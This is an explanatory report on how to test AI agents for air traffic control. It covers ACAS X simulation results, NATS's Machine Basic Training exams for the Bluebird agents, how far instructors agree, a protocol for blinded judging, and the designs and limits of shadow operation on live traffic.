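The fullest precedent for this kind of testing comes from collision avoidance. Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft is dangerously close. TCAS follows hand-written rules, but its successor, ACAS X, looks up the best instruction in a table that its developers computed by optimisation. RTCA, the American standards body, accepted ACAS X in September 2018.

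The main safety measure is the near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Katz and colleagues put the chance that such an event is an actual collision at less than one in ten. Analysts simulate the same encounters with and without the system and calculate

risk ratio = P(near mid-air collision with the system) / P(near mid-air collision without it).

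In earlier modelling, TCAS had a risk ratio of about 0.125 when one aircraft carried it, and about 0.016 when both aircraft carried it and their crews followed its instructions.

Lee and colleagues reproduce a comparison of TCAS with a development version of ACAS X on three sets of simulated encounters:

| Encounters in the set | Near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters, TCAS | The same, ACAS X | Reduction |
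|---|---|---|---|
| 5.96 million | 2.18 | 1.74 | 20% |
| 75.2 million | 4.36 | 3.63 | 17% |
| 100,000 | 411 | 187 | 54% |

ACAS X did better on all three, but the results depended heavily on the choice of encounters. TCAS had almost 190 times as many near mid-air collisions per encounter in the smallest set as in the set of 5.96 million, presumably because the smallest set contained much harder encounters. To calculate a rate per flight hour from these figures, an analyst would also need to know how often aircraft meet in each of these ways.

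ACAS X also cut alerts by about half, from 253,000 to 121,000, over another 293,000 encounters. This matters for safety because pilots who receive too many unnecessary alerts may stop trusting them.

Lee and colleagues applied adaptive stress testing to prototypes of ACAS X. The stress testing found near mid-air collisions from 18 of 100 two-aircraft starting situations and 25 of 100 three-aircraft ones. Ordinary Monte Carlo simulation found none from the two-aircraft situations with the same computing time.

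Many of the failures required very unusual flying, such as a pilot manoeuvring hard against the instruction before obeying it. In one of the more informative failures, two aircraft crossed in height during the five seconds before a pilot responded, so the pilot started climbing from below the other aircraft. In another, three aircraft coordinated in pairs, each received conflicting messages from the other two, and none moved out of the way. The developers already knew about that fault and were working on it.

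In the simulator, sensors had no errors and every pilot obeyed, exactly five seconds after a first instruction and usually three seconds after a later one. The search therefore could not find failures caused by sensor errors or by pilots ignoring instructions.

Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters in which only one of the two systems failed. From 2,700 starting situations, they found 28 paths on which only ACAS X failed and 39 on which only TCAS failed. Some of the ACAS X failures happened because it alerts later than TCAS. Alerting later reduces the number of unnecessary alerts but leaves less time to respond when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. Developers of an agent could use the same method to look for situations that the old version handled but a new version fails.

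Flights with ACAS X revealed problems that simulation had missed. The team flew 279 scripted encounters with real aircraft and used the results to correct the simulator and fix several performance problems. Another nine months of operational flying across the United States led to changes in the traffic alerts and the tracking of other aircraft.

### Why a controller is harder to test

ACAS X acts in the last minute before a possible collision, usually with one other aircraft, and chooses from a short list of instructions. An agent in control of a sector might handle a dozen aircraft for half an hour, and each clearance affects which aircraft meet later. For example, turning AEU666 away from BAW123 may send it towards a third aircraft that will not arrive for ten minutes.

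An encounter model is a poor starting point for testing an agent because it begins with two aircraft already close together, which a good agent would have prevented. The test has to start with traffic entering the sector and let the agent create or prevent the encounters.

The encounter models for controlled traffic also describe encounters that occur under human controllers. An agent might leave fewer close encounters, but they might be more unusual, and ACAS X might resolve a smaller share of them. A provider therefore could not assume that collision avoidance would prevent collisions after an agent's mistakes as often as it does after a human's.

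The risk ratio is hard to adapt to an AI controller. Analysts can rerun an encounter with ACAS X switched off, but a sector with no controller is not a useful comparison. The AI should be compared with human controllers handling the same traffic, and they can't work at 50 times real speed.

### Results for agents that choose clearances

Most published results for Bluebird's agents come from instructors' assessments of a few exercises. Pepper and colleagues describe tools for a large fast-time test, but their results for the agents are assessors' ratings. Kent and colleagues report that Mallard resolved conflicts without creating new ones in a small subset of the training exercises, and they plan a systematic evaluation. These early successes are weak evidence of reliability, because an agent that passed all of ten exercises could still have a failure rate of up to 26% on similar ones, at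 95% confidence.

Kent and colleagues describe older NASA work on agents modelled on how controllers organise their tasks. NASA later put these agents into a Monte Carlo framework called TRAC, which researchers used to test air traffic procedures under varied traffic and weather. This is a precedent for running controller agents through many simulated situations, but Kent and colleagues give no failure counts from it.

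They also review learned agents, including a 2025 study of agents that resolve conflicts with a limited number of instructions. They are impressed by how these methods scale to more aircraft, but warn that many depend on unrealistic conditions, such as perfect information or aircraft that can manoeuvre without restriction. A low failure count under those conditions would be weak evidence of how the same agent would perform when pilots respond late and climbs are uncertain. Comparing results would require knowing the number of aircraft, the number of runs, the number of failures and the uncertainties included. For example, three failures in 1,000 half-hour runs would be consistent with a true rate of about 0.6 to 9 per 1,000.

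Fast-time simulation could test whether Mallard can handle dense traffic. Mallard works in airspace with fixed parallel lanes, and the left and right lanes of a route are 7 nautical miles apart. Aircraft navigating by satellite should stay within 1 mile of their lane, which leaves at least 5 miles between them. When Mallard predicts a conflict, it tries solutions from a ranked list, such as moving two head-on aircraft into separate lanes or sending one to a lower level. It then simulates the whole sector again. If the solution creates another conflict, Mallard tries to fix that too, up to three fixes deep, before going back to try something else. Kent and colleagues expect that dense clusters of aircraft may defeat this approach. Researchers could raise the traffic density in steps and measure how often Mallard runs out of solutions and at what density that becomes unacceptable.

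Researchers would need to choose the simulator for a fast-time test of Mallard carefully, because Mallard checks its plans in Bluebird's digital twin. If the test also uses the twin, it will share any errors in Mallard's predictions and won't reveal them. Researchers could reduce this problem by simulating the test aircraft with a different performance model from the one Mallard uses for planning.

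## How do experienced controllers judge an AI's decisions?

Experienced controllers can judge an agent's method as well as its results. They can object to a clearance that relied on the crew responding promptly or the aircraft climbing at a normal rate, even if no separation was lost. They also notice things that nobody has a formula for, such as whether the agent is preparing for an aircraft ten minutes away. But they can watch only a few hours of traffic, they disagree with one another, and they tend to prefer solutions like their own.

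Controllers' opinions also affect whether anyone will use the agent. According to *Solution space path planning* (2026), researchers have developed many decision tools for controllers, but only a few have reached operations, because controllers were reluctant to accept them.

### From trainee course to machine exam

The most developed test of this kind is Machine Basic Training, in which Carvell and colleagues put agents through an adapted version of the exams for NATS trainees. All new trainees at the NATS college take a five-month course called Area Basic. They study subjects such as weather, aircraft performance and radio discipline in the classroom, and control traffic in about 30 simulator exercises set in an invented sector called Medway. In the simulator, they track the traffic on paper strips and speak to a "pseudo-pilot", who plays the aircraft crews.

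Instructors grade trainees in six areas. Safety includes ensuring separation as well as meeting the separation minima. Controlling is the skilful use of headings, climbs and descents, allowing for what each aircraft can do. Planning means acting early on future conflicts. The other three areas are coordination, communication and human factors, such as the trainee's attitude and ability to recover from mistakes.

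UK Regulation 2015/340 sets the learning objectives for trainees on the course, and the Civil Aviation Authority, the UK regulator, groups them by type of controlling in CAP 794. NATS keeps an internal index that links each objective to the lessons and exams that cover it. Practical exercises test 39 of the objectives, while written and oral exams test the rest, such as aviation law. These requirements are for human trainees, and an agent that passed would not gain a licence. Carvell and colleagues still plan to discuss a formal framework with the regulator.

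Over a year of workshops with controllers and instructors, the team decided which behaviours to require of an agent. They kept most of safety, controlling and planning and part of coordination, and left out human factors and nearly all of communication. Their published list has 22 behaviours out of scope and three only partly in scope.

These omissions make the agent's exam easier than the trainee's. A trainee has to speak clearly and check that the pilot reads each clearance back correctly, while an agent sends text in a fixed format. The agent can also send several clearances at once, although a real radio frequency carries only one at a time. Agreements with neighbouring sectors are already in place, so the agent never has to phone a colleague to negotiate a different level. Researchers can switch off the wind for an agent that can't handle it. Before each exam, they tell the instructors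 which parts of the usual course to disregard.

Developers can run the practice exercises as often as they like, and instructors comment on the results in workshops, but the exam exercises stay hidden from the developers. NATS keeps both sets confidential, so outsiders can't repeat the test, but the team plans to release an open sector and exercises of similar realism.

An exam consists of three 30-minute runs. An instructor watches each run and writes a report that gives a grade in every area:

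| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Fully achieved | No reservations |
| Mostly achieved | Some minor errors |
| Partly achieved | Significant errors and cause for concern |
| Not achieved | Major errors, a lack of technique, or both |

A certified assessor then reads the reports together and decides whether each area is satisfactory. The candidate passes only if every area is. There is no fixed pass mark, but the college expects trainees to get mostly full marks, and the assessor examines every grade below "fully achieved". A candidate will probably not fail for a small isolated error, but may fail for repeating it in run after run.

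### The results for Falcon and Hawk

Carvell and colleagues examined both agents in January 2025 and Hawk again in August. The assessor's final verdicts were as follows, with "pass" standing for satisfactory:

| Agent and exam | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
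| Hawk, August 2025 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Neither agent has passed the whole exam. Falcon did well on coordination because its developers had required its plans to meet the agreed exit conditions. In the January runs, Hawk scored higher than Falcon on controlling because experts had supplied its rules and instructors recognised its techniques, but its score was still too low to pass. Falcon tended to choose highly optimised paths over the orderly, repeatable methods that the college teaches.

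Falcon failed on safety even though it never lost separation. The assessor objected that in several situations Falcon had not ensured separation. The published comments don't describe those situations, but an optimising agent could easily create one. Suppose it plans to climb BAW123 through AEU666's level and to turn AEU666 out of the way two minutes later. The aircraft stay apart in the exam because the second clearance arrives on time. If the radio failed during those two minutes, AEU666 would never turn, and BAW123 would climb into its path. The instructor marks the agent down for relying on the second clearance to keep the aircraft apart.

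Hawk received a similar comment. It kept aircraft separated throughout, but the assessor noted six failures to ensure separation and one unsafe clearance "with retrospective headings applied". Hawk presumably gave the clearance first and the headings that made it safe afterwards. Carvell and colleagues say that a single perceived safety error often lowers a grade severely, so seven in one exam made a low grade very likely.

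Hawk's developers also used the written comments to decide what to change. In January, three aircraft missed their exit levels. One missed by so much that it affected two sectors above, and Hawk did not try to make it circle while it descended. The assessor also thought Hawk's plans were short-term and did not always account for the wider traffic. The developers gave more priority to reaching exit levels, and changed the rules so that Hawk would find conflicts earlier and move aircraft into position before they needed to climb or descend. In August, every aircraft left at its agreed level, and the assessor saw that Hawk consistently planned ahead.

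Some of that improvement may be specific to the exam. Both rounds appear to have used the same three exercises, and by August the developers had read detailed comments on Hawk's first attempt. The changes they describe are general, so they are less likely to have tuned Hawk to those exercises, but testing it on new ones would show whether the improvement carries over. If different instructors marked the two rounds, differences in marking could also explain some of the improvement.

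*Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview with Richard Cannon published by CANSO, the trade body for air navigation providers, gives a further reason for one January failure. The developers had to shorten one agent's planning horizon so it could keep up with the exam in real time, and the agent then struggled with long-term planning and teamwork. Cannon, who doesn't name the agent, attributes the failure to processing power and considers the design sound. He may be right, but a controller has to decide in time, so the instructors were correct to fail the agent.

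The latest round with published results was in August 2025. NATS's March 2026 project update, *Award winning AI research for the future of UK airspace*, mentions no newer one. Kent and colleagues also plan to put Mallard through Machine Basic Training. Their list of assessment areas has interpretability in place of Carvell and colleagues' controlling, so the verdicts may not be directly comparable.

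### What three runs can establish

Suppose a future agent completes all three runs without a serious mistake. If its chance of making one is p in each run, and the runs are independent, the 95% upper bound on p comes from

(1 − p)³ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 0.63.

An agent that made a serious mistake in 63% of half-hours would still have a one-in-twenty chance of completing the exam without one. To lower the upper bound on that rate to 5%, an instructor would have to watch 59 runs without a serious mistake, or nearly 30 hours of traffic. A bound of 1% would take 299 such runs, or about 150 hours. The bound would apply only to exercises like those in the exam.

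Three runs are much better at revealing frequent faults than rare ones. Hawk failed to ensure separation six times in an hour and a half of controlling, or about once every 15 minutes. If a new version still failed at that rate, its chance of getting through another exam without a failure would be e⁻⁶, about 1 in 400. An exam with no failures would therefore be good evidence that the developers had fixed the problem.

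### How far instructors agree

One instructor watches each run, so the result could depend on who is watching. Carvell and colleagues tested this by replaying 19 runs of about 30 minutes each, some by human trainees and some by agents. At least seven instructors scored each run independently. The mean Spearman's rho between instructors was 0.59 and Kendall's W was 0.64.

Both statistics compare the order in which instructors place the runs. In this invented example, three instructors rank four runs from best (1) to worst (4):

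| | Run A | Run B | Run C | Run D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructor 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Instructor 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Instructor 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 |

Spearman's rho compares two instructors at a time. If d is the difference between their ranks for a run, and n is the number of runs, then without ties

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)].

ρ is 1 when the two orders are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Instructors 1 and 2 differ by one place on two runs, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Instructors 1 and 3 also have a ρ of 0.8, and instructors 2 and 3 have 0.4. The mean of the three values is 0.67.

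Kendall's W measures the agreement of the whole group. If the instructors agree, some runs will have very low totals and others very high ones. If they don't, the totals will be similar. With m instructors,

W = 12S / [m²(n³ − n)],

where S is the sum of the squared differences between the totals and their average. Here the average total is 7.5 and S is 35, so W is 420/540, or 0.78. It runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement.

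Mean ρ can be calculated from W as (mW − 1)/(m − 1), where m is the number of instructors, so the two figures are not separate pieces of evidence. For seven or eight instructors, a W of 0.64 implies a mean ρ of 0.58 or 0.59, which is what Carvell and colleagues found. They also shuffled the scores many times to see how much agreement would arise by chance, and the real agreement was clearly higher.

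Agreement better than chance is a low standard for a safety decision. If the scores were continuous and normally distributed, a ρ of 0.59 would mean that two instructors agreed on which of two runs was better about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That is enough to tell a poor agent from a decent one, but not enough to let one instructor decide a close case.

Averaging several instructors' marks improves reliability. If one instructor's marks have a reliability of r, and the instructors' errors are independent, the average of k instructors' marks has a reliability of kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]. With r = 0.59, the reliability would be 0.81 for three instructors and 0.91 for seven.

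Rank correlation doesn't measure differences in strictness. If one instructor marked every run one grade lower than another, their ρ would still be 1, but the stricter instructor would fail more candidates. Carvell and colleagues also calculated intraclass correlations, one form of which counts such differences as disagreement, and report similar results.

The instructors were about as consistent when judging agents as when judging trainees. This is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out bias, because instructors who all marked agents too harshly would also be consistent. The instructors in the study teach the same techniques at the same college, so they might all reject a safe solution that none of them teaches.

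### A preference for familiar solutions

Hilburn, Westin and Borst (2014), in *Will Controllers Accept a Machine That Thinks Like They Think?*, tested this kind of preference by having controllers judge their own work without knowing it was theirs. Westin (2017) describes the experiment in full in *Strategic Conformance*. The term means how closely a machine's way of solving a problem matches that of the person using it.

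In the first week, 16 experienced controllers resolved conflicts in a simulator by hand. In the fourth week they returned for what they believed was a trial of an automated adviser. When a conflict arose, the program proposed a turn, a change of speed or both, and the controller had 15 seconds to accept or reject it. The 512 proposals came from controllers rather than an algorithm. Half were the controller's own earlier solution to the same conflict, and half were a colleague's different but workable one. The researchers had disguised the scenarios, and the controllers said afterwards that they hadn't recognised the replays.

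Controllers accepted 75.0% of their own solutions and 56.6% of their colleagues'. They also took less time over their own, averaging 4.9 seconds compared with 5.9. Both kinds of proposal resolved the conflict, so the 18-percentage-point gap reflects preference more than safety. Controllers could likewise mark down an AI agent that solved conflicts safely but in a style different from their own.

The controllers also rejected their own solutions 64 times out of 256. TU Delft's project page, *MUFASA 2*, gives the count as 61. This rate doesn't measure how often controllers misjudge safety, because the researchers had told them that every proposal would work but might not be the best, and had encouraged them to look for something better. The simulator also ran at four times real speed, and the aircraft couldn't change level. An instructor grading a half-hour run has more time and a different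 task. Still, one controller's yes or no is a poor test of whether a solution is acceptable, because a controller may reject a solution they chose three weeks earlier.

The controllers were less critical when traffic was busy, accepting 74.6% of proposals in complex scenarios compared with 57.0% in simple ones. Westin suggests that time pressure may have kept them from evaluating the advice fully. Instructors who watch an agent live could have the same difficulty when the agent most needs scrutiny, which is a good reason to let them pause and replay the run.

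Westin, Borst and Hilburn, in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, looked for reasons why controllers had rejected their own solutions. Fourteen Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees, met the same right-angle conflict four times without being told it was the same. Seven always turned their chosen aircraft behind the other, four always turned it in front, and three did each twice. Most were consistent in this general approach, but less so in details such as which aircraft to turn. A marking scheme that accepted only one approach would fail several of these controllers over a difference in style.

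The researchers also told five experienced controllers that some advice came from a human and some from automation. The controllers accepted 19 of the 20 proposals, so the label could have made almost no difference to acceptance. In a questionnaire, they still rated the supposedly human advice as slightly safer and closer to their own solutions, and the supposedly automated advice as riskier. Two participants said they had accepted advice they disagreed with. Five people are too few to establish a bias against machines, but hiding the source from judges takes little effort.

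### What controllers want from an agent

Procter and colleagues asked controllers to think aloud while watching Hawk and Falcon. The display marked the aircraft each agent identified as relevant to its next decision and showed Falcon's planned paths. The findings are preliminary, but they show how controllers reach a judgement.

In one case, Hawk treated two aircraft as a potential conflict because the one behind was 12 knots faster. The controllers thought this was far too cautious, since the faster aircraft would gain only a mile every five minutes. In another, Hawk kept an aircraft on a heading when it could have returned to its own route. The display helped the controllers explain the excessive caution, but they still couldn't understand the heading. They liked seeing Falcon's complete plans but found them a lot to interpret.

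Controllers also carried their opinion of an agent from one situation to the next. One described an "increasing amount of negativity" towards an agent that repeatedly failed to act early on a pair of aircraft. Carrying an opinion over is sensible when deciding whether to rely on the agent, but in an exam it could lower the marks for sound clearances later in the run. Procter and colleagues conclude that even a safe and transparent agent can fail to earn controllers' trust if its controlling falls below their standards.

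Controllers judge each other in a similar way. For *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, Procter and Rouncefield (2026) observed work in two UK operations rooms and interviewed controllers. With a colleague they knew well, controllers left more unsaid and took shortcuts that moved aircraft through the sector faster. With someone newly qualified, they were more formal and made their intentions explicit. They could work with an unfamiliar colleague because they trusted the training and validation system.

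A recognised exam might give an agent that same starting level of trust, but the rest would have to come from experience. Procter and Rouncefield found that controllers learn where their existing tools are unreliable and check those cases against other tools. A report of the situations where an agent goes wrong would therefore be more useful to them than an average mark.

### A protocol for judging agents

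At least three people should judge each run. They should include college instructors, who know the marking scheme, and controllers with a current validation for the sector in the test. In the UK, controllers must work at least 14 hours a month to keep their validation. None of the judges should have helped build the agent. Hawk's rules, for example, came partly from interviews with controllers, who might mark it generously for using techniques they had described.

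The judges should see human and agent runs of the same traffic in random order, on the same display, without knowing which is which. The rater test by Carvell and colleagues mixed human and agent runs. Researchers would have to turn the humans' spoken clearances into text and make the agent wait its turn on the frequency, because three clearances in one second would reveal the agent. Afterwards, each judge should guess which runs were human. If the guesses are much better than chance, the blinding has failed and the researchers should report that.

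Runs handled by human controllers also provide a standard for judging the agent. If qualified controllers lose marks on some of the traffic, nobody should expect the agent to be perfect on it. Researchers can repeat a few runs under different callsigns to measure each judge's consistency, and plant unsafe clearances in others to find out how many the judges miss.

Judges should first mark the agent's decisions using only the radar picture and the clearances, and should be able to pause and go back. They should see the agent's plan and reasons only after that, and then record any change of mind. Drawing on earlier research, Westin and colleagues warn that a well-designed explanation can conceal an automated system's errors.

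One controller could also work the neighbouring sector while the agent is running. Karp and Iannotta describe an early Bluebird trial in which an agent controlled recorded traffic between 20,000 and 30,000 feet over London while human controllers worked the sector above and then commented on the agent's performance. A controller in the next sector quickly notices whether the agent hands aircraft over late or at awkward levels. But this controller will probably know that an agent is controlling the other sector, so their comments should be kept separate from the blind marks.

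All judges should submit their marks before discussing them. Westin and colleagues caution that apparent agreement among controllers may come from groupthink when researchers question them in a group.

One judge's safety objection should be enough to start an investigation, because a majority vote would miss more unsafe clearances. Suppose each of three judges has a 70% chance of noticing an unsafe clearance, independently of the others. At least two will notice it 78% of the time, and at least one will notice it 97% of the time. But one objection shouldn't be enough to fail the agent. If each judge also wrongly objects to 10% of sound clearances, at least one will object to 27% of them.

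A judge who objects to one of the AI's decisions should have to name the clearance and say what could go wrong. Researchers can then copy the simulation at the moment the clearance was given and add the slow climb, missed call or radio failure that worries the judge. If the aircraft lose separation under conditions that the panel agreed to before the test, the objection stands. If they don't, or if the simulator can't represent the problem, a separate assessor should decide whether the objection stands and write down the reasons.

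The hardest solutions to judge are safe ones that no instructor would teach. Kent and colleagues say that instructors will review Mallard's solutions partly for their "human-likeness", which could penalise an agent for finding something better. But familiar technique is useful because controllers hand sectors over to one another, as Westin and colleagues point out, and the person taking over has to understand what the last one was doing. The panel can test whether a solution is clear enough for a handover by pausing the run, showing it to a controller who hasn't seen it, and asking what each aircraft will do next. If that controller could take over, and the aircraft would stay separated under the agreed conditions, the judges should pass the solution and record its strangeness only as a comment.

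For example, an instructor might stop BAW123 at 31,000 feet, below AEU666. The agent might instead turn AEU666 left by 10 degrees and BAW123 right by 5, wait until the radar shows both aircraft on headings that will keep them more than 5 miles apart, and then clear BAW123 to 34,000 feet. The judges should pass this, even if it looks odd, because the aircraft will stay apart if the radio fails at any point. If the agent clears the climb before giving the turns, one missed call could leave BAW123 climbing through AEU666's level. The judges should fail that version even if every simulated crew obeys and the aircraft never come within 5 miles of each other.

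## What does shadow operation on live traffic add?

Shadow operation tests whether an agent, and the data links and computers it relies on, can handle live traffic. Nobody selects the situations or cleans the data beforehand, and the agent has to respond before the aircraft have moved on. Shadow operation provides weaker evidence about safety, because the real aircraft obey the human controller. Researchers can judge the agent's clearances one at a time or let it control simulated copies of the aircraft, but neither method fully shows what would happen if the real aircraft followed the agent's clearances.

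### The data link

The trial must not be able to affect real traffic. In the plan that Karp and Iannotta describe, flight data leave the operations room at Swanwick, where the London controllers work, over a strictly one-way link. The data go to servers in the same building, then to the nearby NATS corporate centre, and then to a commercial cloud service, where the researchers work in a "sandbox", an area kept for experiments. The link has firewalls and must meet the UK's cybersecurity standards for critical national infrastructure.

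A one-way link keeps out attackers and prevents a programming mistake from putting one of the agent's clearances on a controller's screen. Copying the data could still slow the system that supplies them, so engineers should compare that system's speed with the link on and off.

The log needs at least three timestamps for each piece of data: when the source system produced it, when it reached the agent, and when the agent responded. Suppose the agent and the controller both decide to level BAW123 off at 31,000 feet, one second apart. If the clocks disagree by two seconds, nobody can tell whether the agent made its own decision or had already received the controller's. Pepper and colleagues say that Bluebird's digital twin logs every state of the system, so researchers can play back a whole session.

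The log should also keep the data exactly as they arrived, including gaps and duplicates. Researchers could then replay the day to a later version of the agent with the same delays and faults. These cheaper tests would show much of what a live trial reveals, although the developers would already know what happened that day.

### Whether controllers see the output

In hidden running, the controllers on duty don't see the agent's proposals, so their decisions stay independent of it and the comparison is fair. A bad proposal also can't distract them.

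In an advisory trial, controllers see the agent's proposals and may use them. This can show whether the advice arrives in time to be useful and whether controllers trust it too much or too little. But agreement between controller and agent is then weaker evidence that the agent's proposals are good, because the controller may have followed the advice. The trial also changes a working air traffic system, since a busy controller could pass a plausible but unsafe proposal on to a real aircraft.

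The FAA's SMART is an example of visible advice. According to FedScoop, the FAA launched it in a limited mode, and the agency's administrator said it was making subtle changes to flight paths from the first day. The controllers' union said it could not speak to SMART's effect on controllers because it had not been involved in designing or testing it (WWNO, *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*, 2026). SMART deals with traffic flow, so its launch is weak evidence of how controllers would treat advice about separation.

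Closer precedents for taking tools into working facilities include NASA's field tests of controller tools in the 1990s and 2000s, and a trial by NATS and the technology company Searidge at Heathrow's digital tower. The tower trial is less relevant to an en route agent, because tower controllers deal with runways and aircraft close to the airport. EUROCONTROL's ARGOS, intended for the Maastricht control centre, would be the most relevant, but it was still a prototype in January 2026.

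A compromise between hidden and visible advice is to seat an off-duty controller in another room with the live radar picture and the agent's proposals. The off-duty controller can say which proposals they would accept but cannot send them. Researchers could also add some unsafe proposals to see how many this controller catches, which they could never do with the on-duty controller.

### One conflict, two designs

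In the usual conflict, the crew of BAW123 wants to climb from 30,000 feet to 34,000, and AEU666 will cross its track at 32,000 in four minutes. The controller will stop BAW123 at 31,000 until the tracks have crossed. The agent would instead turn AEU666 by 15 degrees so that BAW123 can climb to 34,000 without stopping.

In one design, the program resets the agent to the live picture at each radar update. In the other, it copies the live picture once, and the copied aircraft then follow the agent's instructions. The times below are invented.

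| Time | Real traffic | Agent reset at each update | Parallel simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Both aircraft continue as before | Agent proposes turning AEU666 | Agent turns AEU666, and the simulated crew respond 15 seconds later |
| 10:00:06 | No change | AEU666 is still flying straight, so the agent proposes the turn again | Agent waits for the turn |
| 10:00:30 | Controller clears BAW123 to 31,000 feet | The conflict has gone, and the agent proposes nothing | AEU666 is on its new heading |
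| 10:01:30 | BAW123 is level at 31,000 | Nothing to do | Agent sees that the headings will keep the aircraft apart and clears BAW123 to 34,000 |
| 10:04:00 | BAW123 passes 1,000 feet below AEU666 | Nothing to do | BAW123 is level at 34,000, and AEU666 is nearly 8 miles to one side of the real aircraft |
| 10:05:00 | Controller clears BAW123 to 34,000 | Agent may propose the same climb | Agent returns AEU666 to its route |

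#### Resetting to the live picture

With resets, every decision starts from real positions, so the agent's earlier decisions can't lead it into an artificial situation. The aircraft also fly in real wind. Researchers can compare the agent's predictions with what the aircraft do next, at least until the controller issues another clearance.

The agent's memory needs to record that nobody issued its last clearance. If it records that AEU666 has turned, the agent will plan for traffic that doesn't exist. If the program deletes the clearance from memory, the agent will propose the same turn every six seconds. That makes five proposals in the 30 seconds before the controller acts, and the researchers should count them as one decision.

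This design tests only the start of the agent's plan. The agent never has to decide when BAW123 can safely climb or put AEU666 back on its route. An agent that turned aircraft sensibly but never gave the instructions that should follow could still do very well.

The human controller also keeps resolving conflicts before the agent acts. Suppose the agent had proposed nothing by 10:00:30, when the controller stopped the climb. It might have acted ten seconds later, or it might never have noticed the conflict. The live picture can't show which, because the controller's clearance removed the conflict. To find out, the program would have to copy the picture from just before that clearance and run the copy forward without it.

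#### Running a parallel simulation

In the parallel simulation, the agent has to carry out its whole plan. If it turns AEU666 too little, the two simulated aircraft will come too close, and if it doesn't turn AEU666 back, that aircraft will miss its exit point. The researchers can therefore measure losses of separation, missed exit levels and extra distance for the entire plan.

Bluebird's twin already has most of what is needed for shadow operation, since Pepper and colleagues say it can surround a simulated sector with live traffic as well as recorded traffic. With live traffic, unlike in a closed-loop replay, not even the researchers know what is coming.

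But the simulated sector soon differs from the real one. At 10:04, the simulated BAW123 is at 34,000 feet and the real one is at 31,000. Suppose a neighbouring controller phones to ask whether a third aircraft, EXS45, can enter at 34,000. The real controller agrees, because the real BAW123 is well below. EXS45 then also enters the simulation at 34,000, where it may conflict with the simulated BAW123. The agent might have answered differently if the neighbour had asked it instead. The researchers should flag every aircraft whose coordination changed after the simulation began, and report conflicts involving those aircraft separately.

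This drift doesn't grow without limit, since every new aircraft enters from its real position. But it can last longer than any one aircraft stays in the sector, because the agent will be fitting new arrivals around traffic that differs from the real traffic. One solution is to start a new simulation from the live picture every ten minutes and run each for half an hour, so that three are running at any time. The twin should be fast enough to simulate the aircraft in all three, but the agent would have to control three versions of the sector at once.

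Each fresh start also leaves the agent with the controller's unfinished plan. For example, AEU666 may be on a heading that the controller meant to cancel two minutes later. A controller who takes over from a colleague also inherits a plan, but the colleague explains it first. Researchers could exclude the first few minutes from the main score and report them as a separate test of taking over.

A live simulation has less realistic wind than a replay, because the better estimate of the real wind only becomes available later. Keane and colleagues say in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* that the live system will use Met Office forecasts. If the simulated aircraft and the agent both use the same forecast, the agent will know exactly what wind its aircraft will meet, and its plans will look more reliable than they are. Researchers could add realistic errors to the simulated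 wind, or rerun the day's traffic once the better estimate is available.

Resetting tests single decisions fairly in real conditions, while the parallel simulation tests whether those decisions together make a workable plan. Neither design is enough alone, and since both can use the same data link, there is little reason to choose only one.

### What live running can expose

#### Late, missing and contradictory data

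Keane and colleagues explain that live and historical data differ in source and format, so the project needs separate programs to prepare them for the twin. An agent may have worked on years of recorded traffic without ever receiving data through the software that would supply it in operation.

Late data show aircraft in the wrong place. If a position is 12 seconds old, an aircraft at 480 knots has moved 1.6 nautical miles since. Keane and colleagues want the system to continuously monitor the data's age and warn when it passes a threshold. They also describe errors that are easier to correct afterwards than in real time. For example, if two aircraft mistakenly receive the same callsign in the data, a program may join their tracks and calculate an impossible speed. A filter that deletes impossible speeds could then remove real aircraft from the traffic picture.

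One proposed check is to compare the live data with the historical version of the same period. If researchers have already checked the historical data, any large difference points to a fault in the live system. The comparison comes too late to help the agent on the day, but it can reveal a fault that has gone unnoticed for weeks.

#### Computing delay

A simulator can pause while the agent makes a decision, but real aircraft keep flying. Keane and colleagues want the connection between the twin and the agent to be fast enough for the agent to receive the data, make a decision and return a clearance within the necessary time, ideally one radar update interval of about six seconds.

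This could be hard for an agent that checks its plans by simulation. Kent and colleagues designed Mallard to consider every aircraft in the sector and those expected to enter within 15 minutes. One of its hour-long simulations would take 72 seconds at the twin's usual speed, and an aircraft at 480 knots covers 9.6 nautical miles in that time. Mallard could allow for that by planning from where the aircraft should be when it finishes planning, but the controller or a pilot may do something unexpected in the meantime.

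A real-time exam can also reveal that an agent computes too slowly, as it did when Bluebird's developers had to shorten one agent's planning horizon. A live trial adds data-link delays and any traffic peaks that occur. If the agent runs on distant cloud servers, researchers should measure each part of the delay separately, because an operational system might run in the control centre.

#### Closures, weather and unfamiliar traffic

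When researchers build a historical dataset, they can leave out awkward traffic, such as emergency, military or police aircraft. A live sector may contain any of these, and part of its airspace may close with little notice.

The twin therefore needs to detect when it is outside its operational domain, the conditions it was built for. Keane and colleagues say it could then alert the agent that the twin's predictions are no longer reliable. In a future system, the agent might hand control back to a person. A shadow trial could measure how often the agent would do so and how much warning the person would get. If the agent would have handed back control twice a day, with 30 seconds' notice each time, a provider would need a controller ready at all times.

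Thunderstorms are a harder case. When a crew asks for a turn to avoid a storm, the controller hears the request on the radio, but the agent's data contain only the turn, with no reason for it. In the parallel simulation, the same aircraft may fly straight through the storm because nobody has programmed the simulated crew to avoid it. The agent would then appear to have found a shorter route than the controller. CANSO reports that the Bluebird team has been adding weather to its simulations. Until simulated crews react to storms as real crews do, researchers should leave these periods out of efficiency comparisons but still record how the agent behaved.

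### What it cannot expose

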